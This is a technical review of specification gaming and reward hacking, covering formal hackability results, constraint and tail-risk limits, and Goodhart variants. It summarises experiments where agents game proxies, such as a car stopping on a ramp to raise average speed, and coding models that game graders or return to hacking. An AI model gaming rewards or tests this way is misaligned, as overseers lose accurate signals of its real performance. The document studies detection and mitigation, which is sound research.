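# Specification gaming under optimisation pressure: constraint boundaries, hidden tail risk and overfitting to one regime

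## Proxy objectives, constraints and the three failures

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of a task without achieving the result its designers intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare artificial agents that do this to a student who gets a good mark by copying a classmate's homework, without learning the material. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task description, since the learning algorithm worked as it should.

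The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. The proxy objective is the measurable score they train the system on instead, together with any stated limits. For the robot arm, the true objective was a stack of two blocks, and the proxy was the height of one face of a block.

### Policies, returns and a boat race

Much of the research on gaming concerns reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy, usually written $\pi$, is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. Some policies are random and give each possible action a probability. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over an episode. The return varies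 between episodes because the environment, and often the policy, involves chance. Training therefore searches for a policy with a high expected return, $J(\pi)$.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of an agent earning a high return without completing its task. The agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to their reappearance. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human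 players.

This is usually called reward hacking, meaning specification gaming by a system trained on a reward, in which the proxy reward is high but the true objective is poorly served. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, treat the two terms as synonyms and distinguish cases where the reward itself is flawed from cases where the reward is reasonable but the environment allows an unintended route to it. They concede that the distinction is not sharp, as the boat example shows. Points for targets would probably have done little harm on a course where the targets did not reappear, or one without a lagoon. A designer who checks the reward function without the environment the agent will act in can miss the problem.

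An incompetent agent that steers into a wall and stays there also fails to finish the race, but its score is low, so anyone watching the training curve can see that something is wrong. More training may fix it. When an agent games the score, the training curve looks excellent, and more optimisation pressure can make the problem worse, since a stronger agent may find loopholes that a weaker one misses. More optimisation pressure means a harder or wider search for a higher score, through a larger model, longer training, finer actions or more samples.

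### When a proxy can be hacked

How good must a proxy be before it is safe to optimise? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a formal shape. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if, among the policies under consideration, there are two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

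In words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy return rises from 0 to 1 while its true return falls from 2 to 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because any switch that raises the proxy return gains at least one rewarded room and loses at most the kitchen, so the true return cannot fall. Rewarding all three rooms equally can also be safe when their true values differ, within limits. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the equal proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth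 3, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom still earns more proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen but is truly worth only 2.5.

These proxies are safe only because the robot has just eight policies, one for each set of rooms. They stop being safe if the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. For example, under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen has a proxy return of 0.4 and a true return of 1.4. If it instead cleans the attic 50% of the time and never cleans the kitchen, its proxy return rises to 0.5 but its true return falls to 0.5.

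The same thing happens almost everywhere, and the reason is geometric. For any policy, one can count how often it takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, giving less weight to later steps if the problem discounts them. Call these visit counts $F^{\pi}(s,a)$. The expected return is then a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

which is linear in the visit counts. A reward function therefore acts as a direction in the space of visit counts, and the return measures how far along that direction a policy lies. If the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, some small step goes forward along one and backward along the other. When the available policies include all the random ones, a policy that gives every action some chance can shift its probabilities slightly in any direction, so that step always leads to another available policy. *Imperfect World Models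 are Exploitable* (2026) re-proves the result by this route, comparing the gradients of the two returns.

The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same return under it. Skalse and colleagues showed that two natural ways of narrowing the set of policies do not help. Keeping only policies that come close to the best return, or only those that are nearly deterministic, still allows small changes to a policy in every direction. If the set of policies is finite, however, every reward has a non-trivial proxy that ranks the policies differently but is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line.

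The theorem establishes that a bad change of policy exists, but not how large the loss would be or how likely training is to make that change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, partly because it counts policies that no training run would find, such as one that has a dishwashing agent solve climate change.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true return. They generated many small environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, blended each pair to build proxies, and optimised each proxy under steadily rising pressure. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true return first rose and then fell. Random rewards in toy environments are a poor guide to how often this happens with carefully designed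 rewards, so the result mainly shows that the reversal is common but far from universal.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of doing the task. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes perverse proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and sets a threshold for failure. It also fits the boat race well, since hitting targets and making progress plausibly go together for a boat that follows the course, but no longer do in the lagoon. Hackability remains the right notion for asking whether a proxy could mislead, but establishing that it did requires a comparison with some base policy.

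### Adding a limit, and what an average leaves out

Designers who distrust a reward often add a limit. The standard form is the constrained Markov decision process, a sequential decision problem in which the agent maximises its return while keeping a separately counted harm under a budget. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Each step $t$ yields a reward $r_t$ and a nonnegative cost $c_t$, and an episode has a total of each. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write the problem as

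$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected cost of an episode and $d$ the budget. For a delivery robot, the reward might be parcels delivered and the cost the number of seconds spent too close to a person.

A constraint becomes part of the proxy objective and can be wrong in the same ways as a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues remark that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and their weights. Manheim (2018) warns in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that an optimiser may satisfy a constraint early on and find a way around it once it has more search power.

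The formula also constrains only an expectation. Tetteh and Fleming give an example with a budget of 25. A policy runs for 100 episodes, costs nothing in 90 of them and costs 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is

$$\frac{90 \times 0 + 10 \times 100}{100} = 10,$$

comfortably inside the budget, although one episode in ten costs four times what the budget allows.

A measure from finance and risk management, conditional value at risk or CVaR, picks this up. It is the average outcome over the worst stated share of cases. For a random episode cost $C$ and a worst share $\alpha$,

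$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost level that separates the cheapest share $u$ of episodes from the rest. The integral adds up the costs in the worst share and the division turns the sum into an average. With 100 recorded episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the calculation is simple: sort the episodes by cost and average the ten most expensive. In the example that gives $(10 \times 100)/10 = 100$, ten times the mean. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe when this worst-10% average is within the budget, and here it is four times too high.

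The choice of share matters as much as the choice of measure. The table compares their example (middle row) with two other policies under the same budget of 25.

| Costs over 100 episodes | Mean | Average of worst 10% | Average of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every episode | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 in 90 episodes, 100 in 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 in 99 episodes, 250 in one | 2.5 | 25 | 250 |

The top two policies have the same mean, so the constraint in the formula gives the same result for both. The bottom one has the lowest mean and just passes the worst-10% test, yet one of its episodes has a loss of ten times the budget. If each episode has an independent 1 percent chance of such a loss, a 100-episode test will miss it about 37 percent of the time.

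### Three failures and Goodhart's law

Three failures recur when designers optimise a policy against an incomplete objective. In boundary seeking, the policy operates at the limit of what a constraint allows. Hidden tail risk is the risk of rare, severe outcomes that an average or a short test does not reveal. In regime-specific overfitting, the policy performs well by relying on features of the training conditions that other conditions lack. A regime here is a set of conditions, such as a market state, a kind of opponent or a type of task, under which the same behaviour has similar results.

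All three failures are connected to Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. The regressional kind is the mildest. If a measure equals the goal plus random noise, choosing the highest measured values also selects for favourable noise, so the results fall somewhat short of what was measured. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In the causal kind, someone intervenes on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal, like a teacher who raises grades by altering them. The adversarial kind requires another party with its own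 aims, as in the (possibly legendary) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The extremal kind, in which optimisation moves a system into conditions that the designers' model did not cover, bears most directly on the three failures. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. One is model insufficiency, where the designers' simplified model was nearly right over the range they had observed but left out terms that grow large elsewhere. The other is a change in regime, where the relationship differs past some threshold. For instance, wind speed follows one relation to height near the ground and another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned near the ground can be correct there and wrong higher up. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional failures to interpolation and extremal failures to extrapolation, and adds that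 extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

Boundary seeking fits model insufficiency because a designer may choose a limit after watching behaviour that stays well inside it, where the harms that the limit fails to count are small. An optimised policy goes to the edge, where those harms may no longer be small. But reaching the limit is not a failure in itself. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best permitted policy reaches the limit exactly whenever every policy that is best without the limit would exceed it. This is the right result if the limit matches exactly what the designers will tolerate, so boundary seeking can be gaming only when there is a gap between the limit and what it stands for.

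Hidden tail risk is also a kind of model insufficiency, though it fits less neatly. In the 100-episode example, the mean is accurate and the environment hasn't changed, but the mean is being used as a proxy for a concern about bad episodes. This is harmless while costs are spread evenly across episodes, but misleading once training favours a policy that concentrates them. Writers on Goodhart's law often use "tail" to mean something else, the candidates with the highest proxy scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses this second kind of tail for a measure equal to the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher measure goes with a worse result among the top scores. Extreme errors across many candidates and extreme losses from one policy are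 separate problems, but a designer who looks only at typical cases will miss both.

Overfitting to one regime resembles the regime change in Manheim and Garrabrant's model, but the cause can differ. In their model, selection on the proxy pushes the system over the threshold. With overfitting, the regime can change without the policy causing it, as when a market turns or a new opponent appears. If an opponent deliberately looks for unfamiliar conditions, the adversarial mechanism also applies.

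This failure also makes a low proxy score a less reliable sign of incompetence, since a skilled policy can earn one outside its training regime. *Outer vs inner misalignment* sets out four possible results when a policy that earned high reward in training meets a new environment. It may behave incompetently, behave competently and as desired, or skilfully pursue something undesirable while earning either a high or a low reward under the original reward function. In the undesirable cases, high reward points to a misspecified reward, while low reward is goal misgeneralisation, in which the policy keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, compares this with a capability failure caused by changing the contrast of the images an agent sees, so that it can no longer play its game properly. The score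 is low in both cases, so an observer has to compare what the policy does with what it did in the conditions where it scored well.

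## Traffic, pandemic and insulin controllers: stronger agents, worse outcomes

A proxy can be hackable even if no training run ever finds the harmful change of policy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether stronger agents find it more often, in experiments that later work builds on. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents of increasing strength on them, and scored the agents on the intended reward.

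### Four tasks and nine faulty rewards

In the traffic task, the agent sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, where an on-ramp joins a highway or at a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one. In the pandemic task, it receives daily test results for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, but not the true number of infections, and it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing, which has five stages. In the insulin task, it receives a noisy glucose reading from a diabetic patient every five minutes and chooses a dose. The fourth task is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

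Pan and colleagues sort the faults in proxy rewards into three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities in the wrong proportions. A proxy with an ontological fault uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as high average speed in place of short commutes. A proxy with a scope fault measures the right quantity over too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. The table lists all nine pairs of proxy and true reward, with the effect of enlarging the agent's network.

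| Task | What the designers want | Fault in the proxy | True reward falls? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle driving | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
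| Pandemic | Low health, economic and political costs | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Same | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Rewards survival and penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Low cost of treatment | Rewards low health risk instead | Yes | No |

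The true reward fell in five of the nine pairs. In four of those, it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, while the proxy reward jumped and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

### The car on the on-ramp

The clearest transition comes from the highway merge, where the agent drives a car on the ramp and average speed is the proxy for short commutes. With a smaller network, the car merges, and highway traffic slows down a little to let it in. When the network is large enough, the car stops on the ramp and stays there. The cars on the highway no longer have to brake, and because they greatly outnumber those on the ramp, average speed goes up. The people in the stopped car never arrive, so the average commute gets much longer.

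An example with invented numbers shows how average speed can rise while the average commute gets longer. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres per second and cover three kilometres in 111 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds. Average speed rises from 27 to 28.6 metres per second, even though the stopped car counts as zero. But if that car is still waiting when the simulation ends after an hour, the average commute rises from 111 seconds to at least 267.

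Stopping a car is simple, so the threshold presumably depends on which policies training finds rather than on which ones a small network could represent. Either way, results from the smaller networks gave little warning of it, and Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from visible trends will miss some reward hacking.

The pandemic and insulin failures are more open to dispute than the three traffic failures. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposes restrictions earlier, which keeps both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Its true reward is worse only because Pan and colleagues include a political penalty for restrictions imposed before the public sees much illness. In the insulin task, the larger network lowers the patient's risk further but uses more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the safer treatment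 costs more overall. Many doctors would still prefer it, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan later reversed the roles, making health the true reward and cost the proxy.

In Riverraid, a faulty proxy did no harm. Larger networks trained to survive without shooting flew more skilfully, lasted longer and collected points at checkpoints, so the true reward rose too. However, some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level, where it survives without playing.

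### Longer training, finer actions, clearer observations

Pan and colleagues varied three other sources of pressure, each in a single task. In Riverraid, with smooth movement underweighted, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true reward, although enlarging the network had not lowered it. In traffic, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to a coarser or finer grid. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the pandemic task, more random testing gave the agent a less noisy view of infections, and the true reward fell slightly with no clear change in the proxy. The last two results are weaker evidence that agents gain proxy reward at the expense of true reward, because the proxy reward hardly changed. In both tasks, the change seems to have led training to a different policy with a similar proxy reward that happened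 to have a lower true reward.

Pan and colleagues tested whether these proxies were simply bad by measuring the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of an agent, once early in training and once at its highest proxy score. The correlation was usually positive and often strong, though lower in the trained agent. It was negative only for the merge task with average speed as the proxy. Proxy and true reward pairs with a very high correlation showed no hacking, but some with a clearly positive correlation did.

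### Spotting a bad policy without the true reward

The true reward may go unmeasured in real traffic or a real epidemic, so Pan and colleagues tested whether a detector could recognise a bad policy from its behaviour. The detector compares the unknown policy with a trusted one, usually a smaller network that people have checked. It runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, measures the distance between the two policies' action probabilities in the current state. It then takes either the mean or the range of these distances over the run. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by its true reward, and the team left out ambiguous policies.

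The table gives the chance that a detector rates a random problematic policy as more anomalous than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger are standard distances between probability distributions.

| Proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
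| Merge, speed near the merge only | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed for commutes | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, no political cost | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scores below 60 percent on at least one proxy, and without labels nobody would know which detector to use. The samples are also tiny. With seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, 81 percent means 17 correct comparisons out of 21. The two detectors that use mean distance do worst on the stopped car and the early lockdown. This may be because a policy can choose nearly the same actions as a trusted one most of the time and still produce a very different outcome.

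### Penalising where a policy goes

Laidlaw and colleagues built a defence on that difference between actions and their consequences. Their definition of reward hacking requires a correlation $r$ between the proxy and true rewards under a base policy. To compute it, they rescale both rewards to mean zero and standard deviation one over the states and actions that policy visits, then average the product. For the highway merge, the base policy imitates a standard model of human driving. Under it, high average speed goes with short commutes, so a designer who checked the proxy against ordinary driving would approve it. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for much the same pair, but they measured it on runs of the agents in training.

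Write $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ for the discounted visit counts of a policy $\pi$, scaled to add up to one, and $\mu_0(s,a)$ for those of the base policy $\pi_0$. The chi-squared divergence measures how far apart they are:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_0(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}.$$

If $\pi$ visits only states and actions that the base policy also visits, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

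$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the base policy. The proof splits the rescaled proxy into $r$ times the true reward and a remainder, which has variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change in the visits can raise the average remainder by at most the square root in the formula. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

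For example, suppose a policy does only half of what the base policy did, in the same proportions, so that $\chi^2 = 1$, and gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If $r = 0.8$, the square root is 0.6 and the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If $r = 0.3$, the guaranteed rise is only 0.15 standard deviations.

The training method therefore maximises the proxy return minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Language model training usually penalises changes in the probability of each action instead, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of that kind can give a similar guarantee. In their counterexample, the agent nearly always starts in a good state or in a part of the environment where its choices do not matter. From the good state it can move to a bad one that it never leaves, and the proxy wrongly gives the bad state a higher reward. If the base policy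 makes this move with probability 1 percent at each step and a new policy with 2 percent, the action probabilities barely differ, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the bad state's share of the time spent in these two states rises from a half to two thirds. The insulin task has the same structure, because slightly smaller doses, repeated all day, take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

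The next table shows the true reward in the three shared tasks, where values closer to zero are better. Each figure is the median of five training runs at the best penalty strength.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
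| Proxy, penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, all three agents do far worse than the base policy. In traffic, either penalty works. In the insulin task, only the penalty on visits improves on the base policy, and it closes about 86 percent of the gap to an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, it closes only about 11 percent of that gap, so it prevents the damage but improves little on the base policy.

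These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, and a designer would not have it. In traffic, a quarter of the best strength gave a true reward of −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as no penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) raise the same objection in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They also found that the method's policies sometimes still reached states and actions the base policy never visits, where the guarantee does not apply. The method estimates the divergence with a second network that learns to tell the two policies' visits apart, and this network had received too little training. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the stray visits. Their own method trains against the worst reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. It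 does better than Laidlaw and colleagues' method on worst-case reward, which it optimises, and about as well on the true reward.

### When more pressure does no harm

Optimising an imperfect score does not always lead to reward hacking. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the counterexample of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, which makes every score wrong but still ranks the outputs correctly. A common way to apply optimisation pressure is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With this proxy, a larger $n$ never lowers the expected true reward. This is an exception to the rule proposed in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, where Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe hacking as the inevitable consequence of compressing many human aims into a simple score and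 optimising it, and expect it to worsen as models improve.

In a task with many steps, the total constant added over an episode has to be the same whatever the agent does. An extra point per step is harmless if every episode has the same length, but if the agent can prolong an episode, the extra points reward it for delaying.

Wahi also works through a model with five possible outputs and two faulty proxies.

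| Output | Probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

One random output has an expected true reward of 0.31. Under proxy A, best-of-8 raises this to 0.68, because a small sample often contains the good output c but rarely the overrated d or e. A sample of 100 usually contains an overrated output, and the true reward falls to 0.29. Under proxy B, which overrates the most common output, best-of-2 is enough to lower the true reward to 0.18.

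The correlation test in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition rules out only one of these proxies. Over the model's ordinary outputs, proxy B has a correlation of −0.43 with the true reward, so it fails the test before training. Proxy A has a correlation of 0.93 and passes, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues need the penalty as well.

### Overoptimising a reward model

Proxy A's rise and fall is typical of reward models, networks that learn from comparisons of responses to predict which one people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the pattern with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score. They measured pressure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised policy's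 outputs have moved from the original's. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy model and its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The whole gain has gone by $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out.

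*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic fit.

In the 2022 study, larger policies overoptimised about as much as smaller ones and peaked at about the same distance, so model size did not have the effect it had on the highway. A penalty on KL divergence also did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. This seems to conflict with the language-model test by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which training without a penalty cut the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. (For a model that gives one response to one prompt, penalising actions and penalising visits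 are equivalent.) The results are compatible if the penalty mainly stops the policy from going past the peak, as ending training early would, without making the peak higher.

How far a policy can safely go depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward that grows roughly as

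$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. The allowance should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000. That is 500 times as much data, but it only doubles $\log M$, from 6.4 to 12.6. The predicted curve fitted the peak scores closely, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

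### Capability in newer language models

Recent experiments with language models disagree about whether capability makes hacking worse. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a pattern similar to the highway result. In one coding environment, visible hacking began only above a certain model size, when the model could also predict what the grader would accept. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in coding agents. Both weak and strong models passed nearly all the tests they could see, but the stronger ones did much better on hidden tests of the same software. Even the strongest did somewhat worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the hacking rate under the better of two reward designs fell from 25.5 percent at 2 billion parameters to 11.9 percent at 32 billion. Under the other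 design, the reward signal pointed the wrong way at every size.

A likely explanation is that capability helps an agent both to find loopholes and to do the task. In the highway task, small networks could already merge, so extra capability mostly helped them find the loophole. In programming, the honest solution is often harder than the shortcut, so a weaker model may manage only the shortcut. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fits this explanation, since its models began to cheat as their true reward levelled off or dropped.

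*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested the idea more directly, using models that had turned from hacking to honest solutions during training and later went back. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer, returned to hacking. The researchers then capped the number of correct solutions that could count towards each training update. The lower the cap, the sooner both models went back to hacking.

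## Robots with a safety budget: why the best policy sits on the limit

In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the fault lay in the reward. When designers also limit a separately counted cost, they can get that constraint wrong too. Training tends to expose the error because the best permitted policy usually has a cost at the limit. Fan and colleagues prove this in their Boundary Optimality theorem for constrained Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. If at least one policy keeps its expected cost within the limit $d$, but every policy with the highest possible return, ignoring the limit, has an expected cost above $d$, then every best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly $d$.

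The second condition fails if a robot's fastest route happens to avoid every hazard. The limit then changes nothing, and the robot has no reason to use its budget. The theorem applies when causing some harm would increase the robot's reward, which is also when designers are most likely to want a limit.

### Mixing two policies

The proof uses a policy's occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, which is its discounted visit counts scaled, as before, to add up to one. Expected cost, like expected return, is linear in this measure. If $\mu$ is a weighted average of two policies' occupancy measures, then it is the occupancy measure of the policy that chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$. By linearity, this policy's return and cost are the same weighted averages of the two policies' returns and costs.

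Now suppose that some best permitted policy $\pi^*$ costs less than $d$. Take a policy $\pi_r$ that is best when the limit is ignored. By assumption it costs more than $d$. It must also have a strictly higher return than $\pi^*$, since otherwise $\pi^*$ would itself be an unconstrained best policy within the limit. Mix the two, with a small weight $w$ on $\pi_r$. The mixture has a higher return than $\pi^*$, and it stays within the limit as long as

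$$w \le \frac{d - J_C(\pi^*)}{J_C(\pi_r) - J_C(\pi^*)},$$

which is a positive number. So $\pi^*$ was not the best permitted policy after all, and the assumption that it left some budget unspent must be false.

For example, suppose policy A has a return of 10 and a cost of 10, policy B has a return of 30 and a cost of 60, and the limit is 25. Policy A's cost is 15 below the limit. The formula gives a maximum weight on B of $(25-10)/(60-10) = 0.3$, and the mixture with that weight has a return of $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 30 = 16$ and a cost of exactly 25.

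But suppose the sensor records only 80 percent of the true cost. The mixture's true cost is then $25/0.8 = 31.25$, well over the limit. Policy A alone would have a true cost of 12.5, which is still within the limit because A left enough of the budget unused to cover the same sensor error.

The result depends on the robot being able to mix A and B. If it had to choose one, it would choose A and stay at 10. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that random policies can mix strategies to meet a limit exactly, which deterministic policies may not be able to do. Fan and colleagues add that the theorem applies to a neural network only if the network can represent a policy as good as the best one, and that training may still stop at a different policy.

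### The multiplier as a price

Most training methods turn the limit into a price. They solve

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as "a learned price of constraint violation". At a fixed $\lambda$, the agent faces an ordinary task with reward $r - \lambda c$. After each batch of episodes, training adjusts the price with a step size $\eta$:

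$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr).$$

The price rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

In the example, moving from A to B adds 20 to the return and 50 to the cost, so the right multiplier is 20/50 = 0.4. B is the best policy when the multiplier is below 0.4, and A is the best when it is above. Suppose that $\eta = 0.003$, the multiplier starts at zero and training finds the best policy for each value of the multiplier. The agent runs B until the multiplier passes 0.4, then enters a cycle of ten updates in which it runs B three times and A seven times. Over the cycle, the average cost is 25 and the average return is 16, just as in the best mixture. But each policy in the cycle has a cost of either 60 (B) or 10 (A), and the designer gets whichever one is in use when training stops.

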